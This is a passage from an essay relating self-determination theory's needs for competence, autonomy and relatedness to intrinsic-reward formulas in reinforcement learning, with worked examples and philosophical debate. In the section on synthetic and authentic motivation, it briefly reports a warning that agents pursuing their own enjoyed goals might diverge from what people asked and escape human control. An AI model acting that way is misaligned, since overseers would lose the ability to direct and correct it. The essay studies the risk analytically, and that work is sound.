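Lintunen and colleagues then looked through existing reinforcement learning systems for a formula to fit each facet. In many of these systems, a goal is an extra input that determines which reward function the agent is using, and a skill is the policy the agent has learned for that goal. The researchers justified the matches by argument, and they call for experiments on people and machines to find out whether the formulas produce the behaviour that SDT predicts.

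### Effectance as a reward for change

Their formula for effectance comes from Raileanu and Rocktäschel (2020), in *RIDE*, short for Rewarding Impact-Driven Exploration. They wanted an agent to explore mazes that change with every episode, an episode being one attempt at the task. The reward for an action is

*r* = ‖*φ*(*s*′) − *φ*(*s*)‖ / √*N*(*s*′),

where *s* is the situation before the action and *s*′ is the situation after it. A neural network turns each situation into a summary, *φ*, which is a list of numbers, and the double bars give the distance between the two lists. The top of the fraction therefore rewards large changes. *N*(*s*′) is the number of times the agent has been in the new situation during the current episode, so the bottom of the fraction reduces the reward for going back to the same place.

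Suppose an action changes the summary by a distance of 2. The agent earns 2/√1 = 2 the first time it reaches the resulting situation, 2/√4 = 1 the fourth time, and 2/√16 = 0.5 the sixteenth. Without the division, the agent could collect reward indefinitely by opening and closing the same door.

The network learns its summaries from two tasks. In one, it predicts the next summary from the current summary and the agent's action. In the other, it infers the agent's action from two successive summaries. The second task favors keeping features that the agent can influence, such as doors, but not a flickering background.

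In a maze of rooms joined by doors, the trained RIDE agent received an average exploration reward of 0.049 for opening a door, 0.018 for moving forward and 0.007 for turning. An agent rewarded for prediction errors received about the same for all three, between 0.0052 and 0.0056. Raileanu and Rocktäschel also trained agents without task reward in mazes of ten rooms, with a new maze each time. The RIDE agent explored every room, while agents with three other exploration rewards got no further than the fourth.

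RIDE fits effectance well in one respect, since the agent earns reward for a change whether or not the change served a goal. Lintunen and colleagues also connect the falling reward with Robert White's view that effectance motivation depends on novelty. But White thought that interest subsides once a situation offers no new possibilities, whereas RIDE's count restarts with each episode. A door that no longer brought any reward by the end of one episode would bring the full amount again at the start of the next.

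A larger difficulty is that the formula compares the situation after an action with the situation before it, not with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. If somebody else opened a door just as the agent turned round, the agent would presumably receive the reward for it, because the network has learned to detect doors. Lintunen and colleagues regard telling one's own effects from other changes as an unstated precondition of effectance in SDT, and RIDE meets it only in part.

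### Skill use as being easy to tell apart

For skill use, Lintunen and colleagues turn to systems that learn a collection of skills without a task. In one of them, by Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016), in *Variational Intrinsic Control*, the agent picks a skill and follows it until it ends. A second network, the discriminator, then guesses which skill the agent was using from where it started and where it finished. The reward is

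*r* = log *q*(*g* | *s*₀, *s*ₜ) − log *p*(*g* | *s*₀).

Here *q* is the probability that the discriminator assigns to the skill *g* that the agent used, given the starting situation *s*₀ and the final situation *s*ₜ. The term with *q* is highest when the skill leads somewhere that no other skill leads. The probability that the agent picks that skill from *s*₀ is *p*. Because of the minus sign, the agent gets a larger reward for a skill it seldom picks, which encourages it to keep using a wide range of skills.

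Gregor and colleagues gave an agent 30 skills in a grid where, after each step, it had a 20 percent chance of being pushed in a random direction. They fixed *p* at 1/30. If the discriminator gave the right skill a probability of 1, the reward was log 30, about 3.4. At a probability of one half, the reward would be log 15, about 2.7, and at 1/30, which is chance level, it would be log 1, which is zero. The number inside the logarithm is roughly how many different things the agent can reliably do. After training, different skills took the agent to different parts of the grid.

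In the full version of the system, the agent also becomes more likely to pick skills that have earned a high reward from a particular starting point. Lintunen and colleagues match this to observing an opportunity to use a skill.

They match the other half of the facet, observing that one is using a skill, to a simpler reward from Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, known as DIAYN. The agent picks its skills at random with equal probability, so the term with *p* is a constant and can drop out. This leaves

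*r* = log *q*(*g* | *s*′),

which the agent earns at every step instead of at the end. It is high whenever the discriminator can tell from the agent's current situation which skill is in use. In simulated robot bodies, this reward produced skills such as walking and jumping. In several standard tests, one of the skills solved the task even though the agent had never received any reward for it.

That is an impressive result for such a short formula, but DIAYN rewards the agent for behaving recognisably, which doesn't require competence. Two ways of falling over would earn as much reward as walking and jumping if the discriminator could tell them apart as easily. SDT describes a person exercising her capacities, which can normally be done well or badly, whereas the DIAYN reward doesn't measure how well the agent walks.

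### Task performance and learning progress

The simplest formula for doing well at a task measures how far the agent is from its goal. In a system called RIG (Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals), which Ashvin Nair and colleagues published in 2018, the agent compresses what it sees into short lists of numbers and draws a goal from the space of such lists. Its reward is

*r* = −‖*φ*(*s*′) − *φ*(*g*)‖,

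where *φ*(*g*) is the imagined goal and *φ*(*s*′) is the agent's present situation in the same compressed form. (The full formula can also weight some features more heavily than others.) The reward is zero when the two match and becomes more negative as they move apart. The agent sets its own task and measures its own performance, but the reward doesn't depend on whether the task was difficult. An agent whose goal is to stay where it is can do perfectly.

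*CURIOUS* (Colas, Fournier and colleagues, 2018) accounts for difficulty by measuring improvement. Its agent controls a simulated robotic arm in front of two cubes and has four kinds of goal: reaching a point, pushing a cube to a spot on the table, lifting a cube and placing it somewhere, and stacking one cube on the other. The researchers could add goals that involved cubes out of the arm's reach. In about a tenth of its episodes, the agent tests itself on a randomly chosen kind of goal and records a 1 for success or a 0 for failure. Its competence at that kind of goal is the average of its most recent results. Its learning progress is that average minus the average of the same number of results just before those.

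Consider three goals:

| Goal | Earlier success | Recent success | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Learnable | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that preferred success would choose the mastered goal, and one that preferred difficulty would choose the impossible one. An agent that follows learning progress practises the learnable goal and leaves it once its success rate levels off. More exactly, the CURIOUS agent chooses each kind of goal with probability

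*p* = *ε*/*N* + (1 − *ε*) × |LP| / (the sum of |LP| over all goals),

where LP is learning progress, *N* is the number of kinds of goal, and *ε* is a small share of choices that the agent makes at random. If *ε* were 0.1, it would choose the learnable goal about 93 percent of the time and each of the others about 3 percent. The random choices let the agent find out whether it has forgotten something, or whether a goal that used to be hopeless has come within reach.

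The formula uses the absolute value of LP, so a decline in success counts as much as an equal improvement. If the agent's success at a mastered goal dropped from 0.95 to 0.75, that goal would attract it as strongly as the learnable one. This is sensible for an engineer who doesn't want a robot to forget what it has learned, but it is an odd model of satisfaction. A pianist who notices that she is getting worse may well practise more, but hardly because the decline makes her feel effective.

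Learning progress determines which goals the agent attempts and which past experiences it trains on, but it isn't the reward for the arm's movements. While the agent works on a goal, its policy learns from a different internal reward, which is 0 when the situation satisfies the goal and −1 when it doesn't. Similarly, a person might choose chess puzzles because she is improving at them, but while she works on one, she is simply trying to find the winning move.

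Colas and colleagues also wrote the kinds of goal by hand, including the rule for success in each, so the agent chooses what to practise from a list it was given. Comparing success rates would satisfy Oudeyer and Kaplan's definition of intrinsic motivation, because it works the same way whatever the task, but the reward for reaching would not, because it has to specify which numbers give the gripper's position.

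### Capacity growth

Learning progress is also the obvious formula for skills that are getting stronger. For a growing number of skills, Lintunen and colleagues go back to the 2004 system of Chentanez, Barto and Singh, who had marked certain events as salient, such as turning on a light or ringing a bell. When the agent first encounters one of these events, it adds a new skill to its collection, the skill of making the event happen again. Its intrinsic reward on reaching a new situation is proportional to

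1 − *P*(*s*′ | *s*) if *s*′ is salient, and 0 otherwise.

*P* is close to the probability that the skill will take the agent directly from its present situation *s* to the event *s*′, although the model also includes slower routes, with less weight. The first time the bell rings, *P* is about 0 and the agent gets the full reward. As the agent learns to ring the bell, the reward shrinks, falling to half when the agent expects a 50% chance of the bell ringing and to nothing when it is certain.

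This is the weakest match. The agent adds a skill automatically whenever it meets a new salient event, but its reward comes from the surprise rather than from having more skills. The designers also chose which events were salient and left a general rule for salience to later work. Variational Intrinsic Control may come closer, since its term with *p* encourages an agent to keep many skills in use, though Lintunen and colleagues note that in practice the agent's choices can still collapse to a few skills.

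Learning progress appears in three facets of competence in their account: as a guide to which skill is worth using, as a sign that a task is at the right level, and as growth itself. They take this as support for SDT, which treats competence as a single need. It gives some support, but the verbal descriptions may simply be loose enough for the same formula to fit all three. Effectance doesn't fit the formula in any case, because the RIDE reward involves no goals and no measure of success.

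### The trouble with optimal challenge

The difference between the facets matters most for one of SDT's central claims, that intrinsically motivated people seek optimal challenges, neither too easy nor too difficult. SDT texts differ on what counts as optimal. In 1985, Deci and Ryan suggested that people prefer tasks at which their chance of success is below one half. In 2017, Ryan and Deci wrote that people should succeed at the vast majority of the tasks they undertake, with occasional harder ones.

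Deterding and colleagues examined the claim with a deliberately simple model. Let *s*(*t*), a number from 0 to 1, be how well a person does on attempt *t*. If competence is task performance, her satisfaction is

*C*(*t*) = *s*(*t*).

If competence is capacity growth, it is

*C*(*t*) = *s*(*t*) − *s*(*t* − 1).

They then compared a very easy task, at which the person succeeds fully on her first attempt, with a moderate one (success of 0.5) and a very hard one (success of 0.1). They assumed a standard learning curve, in which people gain a lot from early practice and less and less from later practice. Applied to the gap between the person's present success and perfect success, with the values they chose, the curve is

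*s*(*t*) = 1 − (1 − *s*(0)) × 2 / (1 + exp(0.2*t*)).

After one round of practice, the two versions of competence give opposite rankings:

| Task | First attempt | Next attempt | Satisfaction from performance | Satisfaction from growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Moderate | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Very hard | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.09 |

If competence is performance, people who want to feel competent should always take the easiest task available, which contradicts the claim that they seek challenges. If competence is growth, they should take the hardest task they can learn and eventually move on to another. By the fifteenth round of practice, the moderate task yields a gain of only about 0.01, so a new task of the same initial difficulty would be more satisfying. Deterding and colleagues conclude that, of the versions they modelled, only growth fits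 SDT's wider view that the need for competence leads people to develop their abilities.

That conclusion seems right, but the growth version favours the hardest task rather than a moderate one, because the model assumes that people learn every task at the same rate. If they learned the very hard task at a quarter of the normal rate, the first gain would be about 0.02 and the model would favour the moderate task. Favouring moderate difficulty therefore depends on an assumption about learning that the verbal theory doesn't state. Deterding and colleagues invite objections of this kind, since they built the model partly so that people who disagree with it would have to specify their own.

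The evidence from people is divided in the same way as the model. In questionnaires given after a game, people report feeling steadily more competent as the game gets easier. Yet people who are free to choose often pick very hard games and keep playing them despite constant failure. This is probably because the questionnaires measure performance while the choices reflect growth.

The wording of the questionnaires supports this. The competence scale of the Intrinsic Motivation Inventory asks people whether they were good at the activity, whether they were skilled and whether they were satisfied with their performance. Another common scale, the Basic Psychological Need Satisfaction and Frustration Scale, asks whether they feel capable, and confident that they can do things well. In the three general scales they examined, Deterding and colleagues found only one item about growth, "I have been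 able to learn interesting new skills recently", and none about effectance. Skill use hardly appears either, though one item asks people whether they get much chance to show how capable they are.

These scales predict many outcomes well, and Deterding and colleagues don't claim that their reading of the items overturns decades of validation. But an intervention that increased only effectance or growth might appear to fail when measured on such a scale. A newer questionnaire for video games, co-written by Richard Ryan, is meant to cover both performance and growth. In 2021, Ten and colleagues recorded which tasks people chose in an online game. A model that combined performance, growth and a preference for reducing uncertainty fitted the choices best. If that result holds elsewhere, none of the single formulas will be enough to explain which tasks people choose.

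### Information, control and variety

Other well-known formulas reward something broader than competence. Moreno-Bote, Haefner and colleagues (2026), in *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior*, treat several of them as variations on one sum, which adds up over time

(variety of the agent's actions) + *α* × (unpredictability of what follows).

Both quantities are entropies, a standard measure of how evenly probability is spread over the possibilities. The maximum occupancy principle normally sets *α* to 1, so the agent seeks as many different sequences of actions and situations as it can. A simulated four-legged creature with this reward walked, jumped and turned, while one rewarded for speed to the right only ran to the right. A negative *α* approximates empowerment, which favours having many possible actions, each with a predictable result. If "situation" is redefined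 as the agent's state of belief, a large positive *α* approximates information gain, which favours events the agent could learn from. Empowerment is the closest of these to competence. Information gain is closer to curiosity, and under maximum occupancy a skill matters only if it opens up more possibilities.

*Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) defines empowerment as the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to its later observations. This capacity is the most information that the actions could carry about what the agent will observe. It is high when the agent can reliably bring about whichever of many outcomes it chooses. Variational Intrinsic Control estimates this quantity. Gregor and colleagues stress that empowerment measures control, not understanding, since an agent can often control its surroundings well without being able to predict them in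 detail.

How much control an agent has depends on its skills as well as its surroundings. Gregor and colleagues showed this with a grid in which a safe corridor led to an open square. Only sideways moves were safe on half of the square's cells, and only vertical moves on the other half. Any other move sent the agent to a corner where it was stuck for a long time. Moves also sometimes failed, so an agent that planned a whole sequence in advance soon lost track of which kind of cell it was on. Under the older calculation of empowerment, which considers only fixed sequences of actions, the square offers little control and the agent should stay in the corridor. But an agent that looked before each step learned to reach many different places in the square. Gregor and colleagues argue that an agent should head for places where it will have the most control after learning, even if it has little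 control there now, which is quite close to the growth version of competence.

### Attraction to noise

A robot that earns reward for surprise has a well-known weakness, which researchers often illustrate with a television showing random static. The robot can't predict the next image, so its prediction error stays high and it keeps earning reward for watching. Everything else in the house becomes less rewarding as the robot learns to predict it.

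Raileanu and Rocktäschel tested this by adding a ball to one of their mazes. The ball changed to a random colour whenever the agent took a particular action. The agent with the prediction-error reward was drawn to the ball and did worse at the maze. An agent rewarded for reaching rarely seen situations needed longer to train, probably because each new colour made a familiar place look new. The RIDE agent did well, which Raileanu and Rocktäschel attribute to its summaries leaving out what the agent can't influence.

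Learning progress should avoid the trap for a different reason. If there are six equally likely colours, the agent can guess the next one correctly about a sixth of the time, both now and after a thousand attempts, so its progress is zero, as with the impossible goal. In practice, the agent has to estimate its progress from a limited number of attempts, and chance can look like learning. If success at some goal is a coin toss and each average covers ten attempts, the two averages will typically differ by nearly 0.2, about as much as the genuine progress in the earlier example. CURIOUS uses the absolute value of the difference, so these chance differences don't cancel out. Longer runs of tests would reduce the problem, but the agent would then be slower to notice real progress.

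Moreno-Bote and colleagues list similar traps for other formulas. An agent that seeks information will watch the television until it finds out that there is nothing to learn. An agent that follows the maximum occupancy principle could spend its life at an enormous roulette table, because every bet opens up new sequences of events. Empowerment should be safer, because an agent gains no control from outcomes it can't choose.

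Whether the ball is a trap depends partly on what the formula is for. A child who found a ball that changed colour when she touched it would probably play with it, and White would have considered this a good example of effectance. He thought that people stay interested when their actions keep producing variations on something familiar. But he also expected them to lose interest eventually, whereas an agent rewarded only for prediction error never would.

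### What a match shows

A formula that fits one of the facets reproduces an effect that SDT attributes to competence. The CURIOUS agent moves on from tasks it has mastered, ignores hopeless ones and returns to skills it is losing, much as an intrinsically motivated person might. This is useful to psychologists because it shows that a simple mechanism can produce the pattern. It is weaker evidence that people use the same mechanism, since different formulas could produce similar behaviour.

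The match is also looser than it appears from the names, because every facet requires observing something. RIDE doesn't clearly meet this condition. Raileanu and Rocktäschel use the network's summaries only to calculate the reward, and the policy learns a separate representation. The policy therefore has no access to the measure of impact, which affects it only through changes to its weights. CURIOUS comes closer, because the agent records its successes and failures and uses this record to decide what to try next.

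In SDT, competence is "a felt sense of confidence and effectance in action" rather than an attained skill (Ryan and Deci, 2002). The facets describe what this feeling is about, and the formulas measure those things but not the feeling itself. An arm that compares two averages of ones and zeros has a record of its competence in the ordinary sense, but the record doesn't show that the arm feels competent.

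Deterding and colleagues reply to this objection that the feeling of competence should track real improvement fairly closely. According to SDT, people evolved to seek felt competence because doing so makes them more capable. A feeling that didn't respond to improvement would have served them badly, so a formula for objective growth is a reasonable first guess at when people will feel competent.

This is a good argument for using the formulas in psychology, but it applies only to creatures that have the feeling. In people, the feeling is supposed to motivate practice. Colas and colleagues got their agent to practise by programming the comparison directly, so its behaviour can be explained without any feeling. Someone who thinks that having the right function is enough for having a feeling could still disagree. But SDT also connects competence with autonomy, vitality and psychological growth,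 which none of these formulas includes.

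## Autonomy and relatedness: the needs that are harder to translate

The formulas for competence at least measure something psychologists talk about, such as getting better at a task. It is much less clear what a formula for autonomy or relatedness should measure. Engineers often call their agents autonomous, and some have written rewards that depend on other agents, but they usually don't have SDT's concepts of autonomy and relatedness in mind.

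### Four things called autonomy

People who call an agent autonomous may mean any of four things:

- It acts without supervision. A delivery robot finds its own way to an address.
- It chooses among goals that someone has given it. The robot has twenty addresses and decides which to visit next.
- It generates its own goals. The robot starts practising how to climb kerbs, which nobody put on a list.
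- It endorses its goals on reflection. The robot considers whether delivering parcels is worth doing, and would act differently if it concluded that it wasn't.

SDT uses "autonomy" to mean endorsement, which doesn't require the other three. A nurse who follows somebody else's protocol under close supervision acts autonomously if she agrees with it. A man who jogs to avoid feeling ashamed may have set the goal himself and need no supervision, but his motivation is still controlled.

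Roboticists use a different scale. *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) puts robots that work out how to accomplish an assigned task at the bottom, and robots that also set their own sub-goals above them. At the top are robots that keep discovering new goals through signals such as novelty, surprise or growing competence. Even these robots have an assigned "meta-task", to learn as much as possible, and the paper reserves the setting of final goals for humans or fully autonomous systems. Because the scale ranks robots by how much their designers leave open, a robot could reach the top without endorsing anything.

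### Agents that set their own goals

The most developed work on machines that generate goals concerns autotelic agents, a term from the Greek words for "self" and "end". *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) uses it for agents that are intrinsically motivated to represent, generate, pursue and master their own goals, as children do when they play. The agent starts in an environment with no reward function, so it has to supply its own.

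Colas and colleagues define a goal as a pair,

*g* = (*z*, *R*),

where *z* is a compact description of the goal, such as the target position of a block or an encoded sentence like "put the cylinder in the drawer". *R* is a function that measures whether, or how nearly, the agent has achieved it. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent receives rewards but has no access to the function that computes them. An autotelic agent has the function, so it can compute its own rewards by repeating this loop:

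1. It observes its starting situation.
2. It picks a goal from those it can represent, using a goal-sampling rule.
3. It acts on a policy that takes the goal as an input, and stores what happens in memory.
4. It draws a batch of past experiences from memory and relabels them with other goals. If the agent tried to put a cup on a shelf and dropped it, the attempt failed, but it is still a good example of how to put a cup on the floor.
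5. It computes a reward for each relabelled experience and uses these rewards to improve its policy.
6. It updates its goal descriptions, its measures of success and its goal-sampling rule.

The most advanced autotelic agents learn all of these parts. But Colas and colleagues call any agent autotelic if it selects its own goals, even if designers wrote the list of goals and the tests for success. The CURIOUS arm chooses what to practise from a list, so it is autotelic, but it is autonomous only in choosing among given goals. The RIG agent comes closer to generating goals, because it imagines them from what it has learned about its surroundings.

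Colas and colleagues also give an example of how little the term can require. Agent57, a program that plays video games, sets the balance between its game reward and its exploration reward at the start of each episode. Its developers treated this mechanism as separate from the agent. Colas and colleagues point out that if one counts it as part of the agent, Agent57 becomes autotelic, because it now chooses its own reward function. The program is the same in both cases. The definition of intrinsic reward had a similar problem with the location of the critic. Autonomy in SDT can't depend on where someone draws this boundary, since the jogger's shame is already inside him and still controls him.

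Nothing in the loop amounts to endorsement. Colas and colleagues borrow a definition from psychology in which an organism is committed to its goals, but in the algorithm this commitment means only that the goal influences what the agent does. The goal-sampling rule evaluates goals, for instance by ranking them by learning progress, but the agent cannot question the ranking. A person, by contrast, can notice that she is improving quickly at a phone game and still conclude that it is a waste of her time.

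### Reflecting on one's aims

*Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (Ward, 2025) treats the ability to reach that kind of conclusion as part of self-awareness, one of its three conditions for personhood. The idea comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who thought that persons must have second-order volitions, or preferences about their own preferences. For example, a smoker may want to stop wanting cigarettes, while another who wants them just as much has no objection to the desire.

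Ward separates self-reflection from kinds of self-awareness that are easier to test. For example, language models that researchers had trained to make risky choices could describe themselves as risk-taking, even though the training examples never mentioned it. But knowing that one takes risks is different from approving of it, and self-reflection requires a system to evaluate its aims and change those it doesn't approve of. Ward knew of no evaluation of this ability in AI systems, and thought it unclear whether any existing system had it.

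It isn't obvious what such an evaluation would measure. The standard theory of rational agents assumes that an agent maximises a fixed utility function, which leaves nothing for reflection to change. Ward also leaves open whether a language model could reflect by reasoning within a single conversation or would have to keep learning. If it has to keep learning, a model with fixed weights can't reflect.

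Frankfurt's standard may also be stricter than SDT requires. Psychologists attribute intrinsic motivation to toddlers and monkeys, who presumably don't have preferences about their preferences. Their actions may count as self-endorsed simply because they feel willing and have no inner conflict. But it is no easier to show that a machine meets this weaker standard. A robot with a single reward has no inner conflict, but neither does a stone rolling downhill, so the absence of conflict is poor evidence of willingness.

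### Does autonomy require staying alive?

Some philosophers and cognitive scientists would ground autonomy in something more basic than reflection. They take an enactive view of the mind, on which thinking and perceiving consist in an organism's active engagement with its surroundings. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (Rafiee and Sutton, 2026) applies this view to machine learning. Its criticism comes from inside the field, since Richard Sutton co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning.

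Rafiee and Sutton ask whether an agent can evaluate its own behaviour, and where its standards of success come from. In their account, a reinforcement learning agent can evaluate itself because it learns from the consequences of its actions whether they were good, whereas a system that learns from labelled examples can't, because people supply the right answers. But the reinforcement learning agent's standard of success is the reward function, which comes from outside the agent. Rewards for curiosity and learning progress make the standards less rigid, but Rafiee and Sutton still think full autonomy, with norms that arise from the agent's own organisation, "remains unrealized".

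They think that organisms have such norms because they must keep themselves going. A bacterium that fails to find sugar runs out of energy, its membrane breaks down, and it dies. Sugar is therefore good for the bacterium regardless of what anyone thinks. If someone reverses the sign of a game-playing agent's reward, training will produce an agent that loses as skilfully as the old one won, and it will be no worse off. Winning counted as success only by a standard that could just as well have been the opposite, so the agent has no stake in what it does.

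This is better than the argument that a designer wrote the reward, because it doesn't depend on where the system came from. An engineer could build a machine with norms of its own, as long as the machine's activity kept it in existence.

The robot that seeks its charger looks like such a machine, but it would still exist without charging. If its battery runs flat, the robot stops running. Someone can plug it in a month later and it will carry on with the same policy, which a starved animal can't do.

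Suppose an engineer stores the policy in memory that loses its contents without power. Charging now preserves something that would otherwise be lost for good. If the enactive premise is right, the robot may have acquired its own norms through a change of memory chip, which is hard to believe because it behaves exactly as before. An enactivist can reply that the robot still doesn't produce and repair its own parts as a cell does, and that real autonomy requires this self-production, which enactivists call autopoiesis.

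The reply is consistent, but the robot raises another problem. If it were rewarded for driving away from the charger, charging would still be good for it by the enactive standard, yet it would have no tendency to charge. Self-maintenance may explain why something can be good or bad for a system, but psychologists who study motivation want to know what moves the system to act.

Human beings are also a difficulty for this premise. A hunger striker acts against her own survival and may endorse this more fully than anything else she has done. An enactivist could say that she is maintaining something other than her body, such as an identity. But then it is unclear what would count as self-maintenance in a machine. Rafiee and Sutton leave this open, suggesting battery state, hardware integrity or learned competence. If learned competence counts, the CURIOUS agent already maintains itself, because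 it resumes practising skills it is losing. So the premise seems either to rule out the hunger striker or to let in machines it was meant to exclude.

Functionalists reject the premise. They hold that a state counts as a goal because of the part it plays in a system, whatever the system is made of and whether or not its survival is at stake. Under Ward's functionalist condition, a system is an agent to the extent that it adapts its behaviour robustly, across a range of general environments, to achieve coherent goals. The robotics survey *Utility Theory based Cognitive Modeling in the Application of Robotics* (2023) likewise describes agents that select goals from drives "established by evolution or by the system designer". *Innate-Values-driven Reinforcement Learning based Cognitive Modeling* (2024) borrows the enactivists' description of an agent as a self-organising system with needs, but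 models those needs with expected utility theory, which makes no reference to survival.

The functionalist reply is convincing about goals, but having goals is not enough for autonomy in SDT's sense. A robot that delivers parcels reliably in any weather has a goal by this standard, but may still be unable to assess whether the deliveries are worth making. Functionalists would also have to require a process that assesses the agent's goals and can change them. That is close to what Ward calls self-reflection, so functionalists and SDT researchers could agree on what to look for. Enactivists would still require a body that sustains itself.

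### Synthetic and authentic motivation

Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) make a similar division in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*. Their functionalist perspective covers only what an agent produces, while their ontological perspective also covers the process and the producer. They find that agents built around language models, which can use tools and act in several steps, are creative to some extent from the functionalist perspective. From the ontological perspective, they think these agents lack several things, including intrinsic motivation, because the agents work only on external inputs.

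They acknowledge that reinforcement learning has long used intrinsic rewards, but call these an "approximate, synthetic version of intrinsic motivation". In their view, an exploration bonus only gives the agent an incentive to find solutions with desirable properties. Authentic intrinsic motivation would involve an interest in the task itself, or even choosing and reframing the task to make it more enjoyable.

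If the objection is only that somebody gave the agent an incentive, it repeats the argument about the designer and fails for the same reason. Franceschelli and Musolesi make the stronger point that intrinsically motivated actions are volitional and self-endorsed, which agrees with SDT. They think the agent's actions lack these qualities because it lacks consciousness and self-awareness, so a functionalist about consciousness might disagree with them. They also argue that such an agent can't refuse to generate a response. This is true in a narrow sense, but the response can itself be a refusal.

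They warn that the authentic form might be disruptive, because a task that an agent enjoys may be useless or too far from what people asked for, and this could allow agents to escape human control. The risk is real, but it doesn't depend on authenticity. An agent with an ordinary bonus for prediction errors already neglected its maze for a ball that changed colour. Nor would endorsement necessarily make things worse, since an agent could endorse doing what people ask, as the nurse endorses her protocol. The warning applies best to agents that generate their own final goals, whether or not they endorse them. Franceschelli and Musolesi separately write that an agent that sets its own goals and develops its own reward functions may diverge too far to be useful.

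### Rewards that depend on other agents

Relatedness has received less attention than autonomy, but researchers have designed many rewards that depend on other agents, mostly to make groups cooperate. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) used two games in which five agents each earn a reward of 1 for every apple they collect. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents leave the field to clear waste from the water supply. In Harvest, apples grow back faster where more remain, and never grow back in an area that the agents have stripped. In both games, selfish agents earn more reward at first, but their behaviour later leaves everyone worse off.

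Hughes and colleagues gave the agents a dislike of inequality, using a formula from behavioural economics:

*U*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − *α*/(*N* − 1) × Σ max(*r*ⱼ − *r*ᵢ, 0) − *β*/(*N* − 1) × Σ max(*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ, 0).

*r*ᵢ is agent *i*'s own reward, *N* is the number of agents, and each sum runs over all the other agents *j*. The *α* term grows as others get ahead of agent *i*, which crudely models envy, and the *β* term grows as agent *i* gets ahead of others, which crudely models guilt. Because agents collect apples at different moments, the comparison in these games uses running totals in which older rewards count for less.

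The strongest results came with *α* = 5 and *β* = 0.05. Suppose three agents have rewards of 4, 2 and 0. The middle agent loses 5/2 × 2 = 5 to envy and 0.05/2 × 2 = 0.05 to guilt, so it ends up with 2 − 5 − 0.05 = −3.05. If all three agents had received nothing, it would have ended up with 0.

Guilt helped the group most in Cleanup. Envy worked much better in Harvest, even when only one of the five agents had it, because an envious agent used a beam to fine the others when they took too many apples. This is a useful result about cooperation, but fining others out of envy is not a good example of feeling connected to them.

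Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded agents for affecting what others do. After an agent acts, the calculation considers other actions it could have taken and how a second agent would have responded to each. It averages these responses and compares the average with the second agent's response to the actual action. If the second agent would go left with probability 0.5 on average, but with probability 0.9 after the actual action, the influence reward is

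0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37.

It is zero if the second agent would have responded in the same way regardless.

The groups with influence rewards collected more apples in both games. In one round of Cleanup, only one agent had the reward, and it learned to stand still except when going after an apple. The others could tell from its movements that there was an apple outside their field of view. When Jaques and colleagues gave agents a separate channel for messages, training the messages on influence alone produced the best results in Cleanup. The researchers acknowledge that an agent may influence others in uncooperative ways, though they think messages are safer because the listener can ignore them.

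Jaques and colleagues describe influence as a social form of empowerment, which puts it closer to competence than to relatedness. It is also a better formula for effectance than RIDE, because it compares what happened with what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

The inequity formula can't represent the need to feel connected and cared for, because both social terms are always zero or negative. When other agents have exactly as much as an inequity-averse agent, it gets the same reward as it would from those apples alone, and any inequality reduces that reward. Company can therefore only make it worse off, whereas a person who needs connection is worse off alone. The influence reward is never negative, and an isolated agent can't earn any, so an agent with this reward does have a use for company. But it would earn more from a crowd of strangers who react to its every move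 than from a friend whose behavior is hard to influence.

Neither formula includes how others regard the agent, so neither can represent being cared for. The inequity formula also measures only how much others receive, not whether they want it. Ward argues that caring about somebody's preferences for their own sake requires preferences about preferences, and notes that the same capacity makes spite possible.

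Frequent interaction is weak evidence of relatedness for a similar reason. In *Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments* (2022), two agents exchange messages that help them coordinate which goals they choose, but colleagues who dislike each other often do the same.

### Can a machine internalise a goal?

SDT's scale of regulation describes how far a person has made an outside demand her own, so the equivalent in a machine would be a goal that moves along the scale. According to Lintunen and colleagues, SDT still largely lacks formal models, and the few that deal with changing goals or motivation are only partly relevant.

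*A dynamic computational model of employees goal transformation* (2019) followed 128 employees for half a year. Those who felt their supervisors supported their autonomy reported more satisfied needs and more intrinsic work goals, while controlling supervision was associated with frustrated needs and more extrinsic goals. The researchers then simulated how the employees' extrinsic goals changed. But Vansteenkiste, Lens and Deci, in *Intrinsic Versus Extrinsic Goal Contents in Self-Determination Theory*, distinguish the content of people's goals from their motives for pursuing them, and the scale of regulation is about motives.

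*A dynamic computational model of motivation based on self-determination theory and CANN* (2019) comes closer, since it models the scale itself with a neural network and applies the model to both human and artificial motivation. But a program can represent a motive as "identified" without identifying with anything, just as it can track a patient's temperature without having a fever.

Ordinary training resembles internalisation in that the reward first comes from outside the agent, and the behaviour is later encoded in its weights and may continue without the reward. But introjected regulation shows that being internal isn't enough, and the cause of the change is also different. *The roots of physics students' motivations* (2015), which presents the scale as a series of stages, follows SDT in explaining internalisation by how well an activity meets a person's needs. Training changes an agent's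 weights in whatever direction raises the reward, whether or not any need is met.

Some levels of the scale still have rough counterparts in artificial agents. An agent that can detect whether a reward is available, and works only when it is, resembles someone under external regulation. The guilt term in the inequity formula resembles introjection because it is an internal penalty that discourages the agent from doing what would otherwise increase its reward. The resemblance is limited, since a student who does her homework out of guilt feels torn, while the agent's rewards from apples and its penalties are added into a single number.

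Identification is harder. *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation in Intelligent Systems* (Lieberman, 2020) describes a system that receives a goal from outside and works out whether and how that goal fits its internal ones. The future epidemiologist does something similar when she accepts that she needs statistics. A planning program could probably do this reasoning, but it would have to start from internal goals, which raises the question of whether it endorses those. Integration would require the agent to compare all its goals with one another and give some up, which again calls for the reflection Ward describes.

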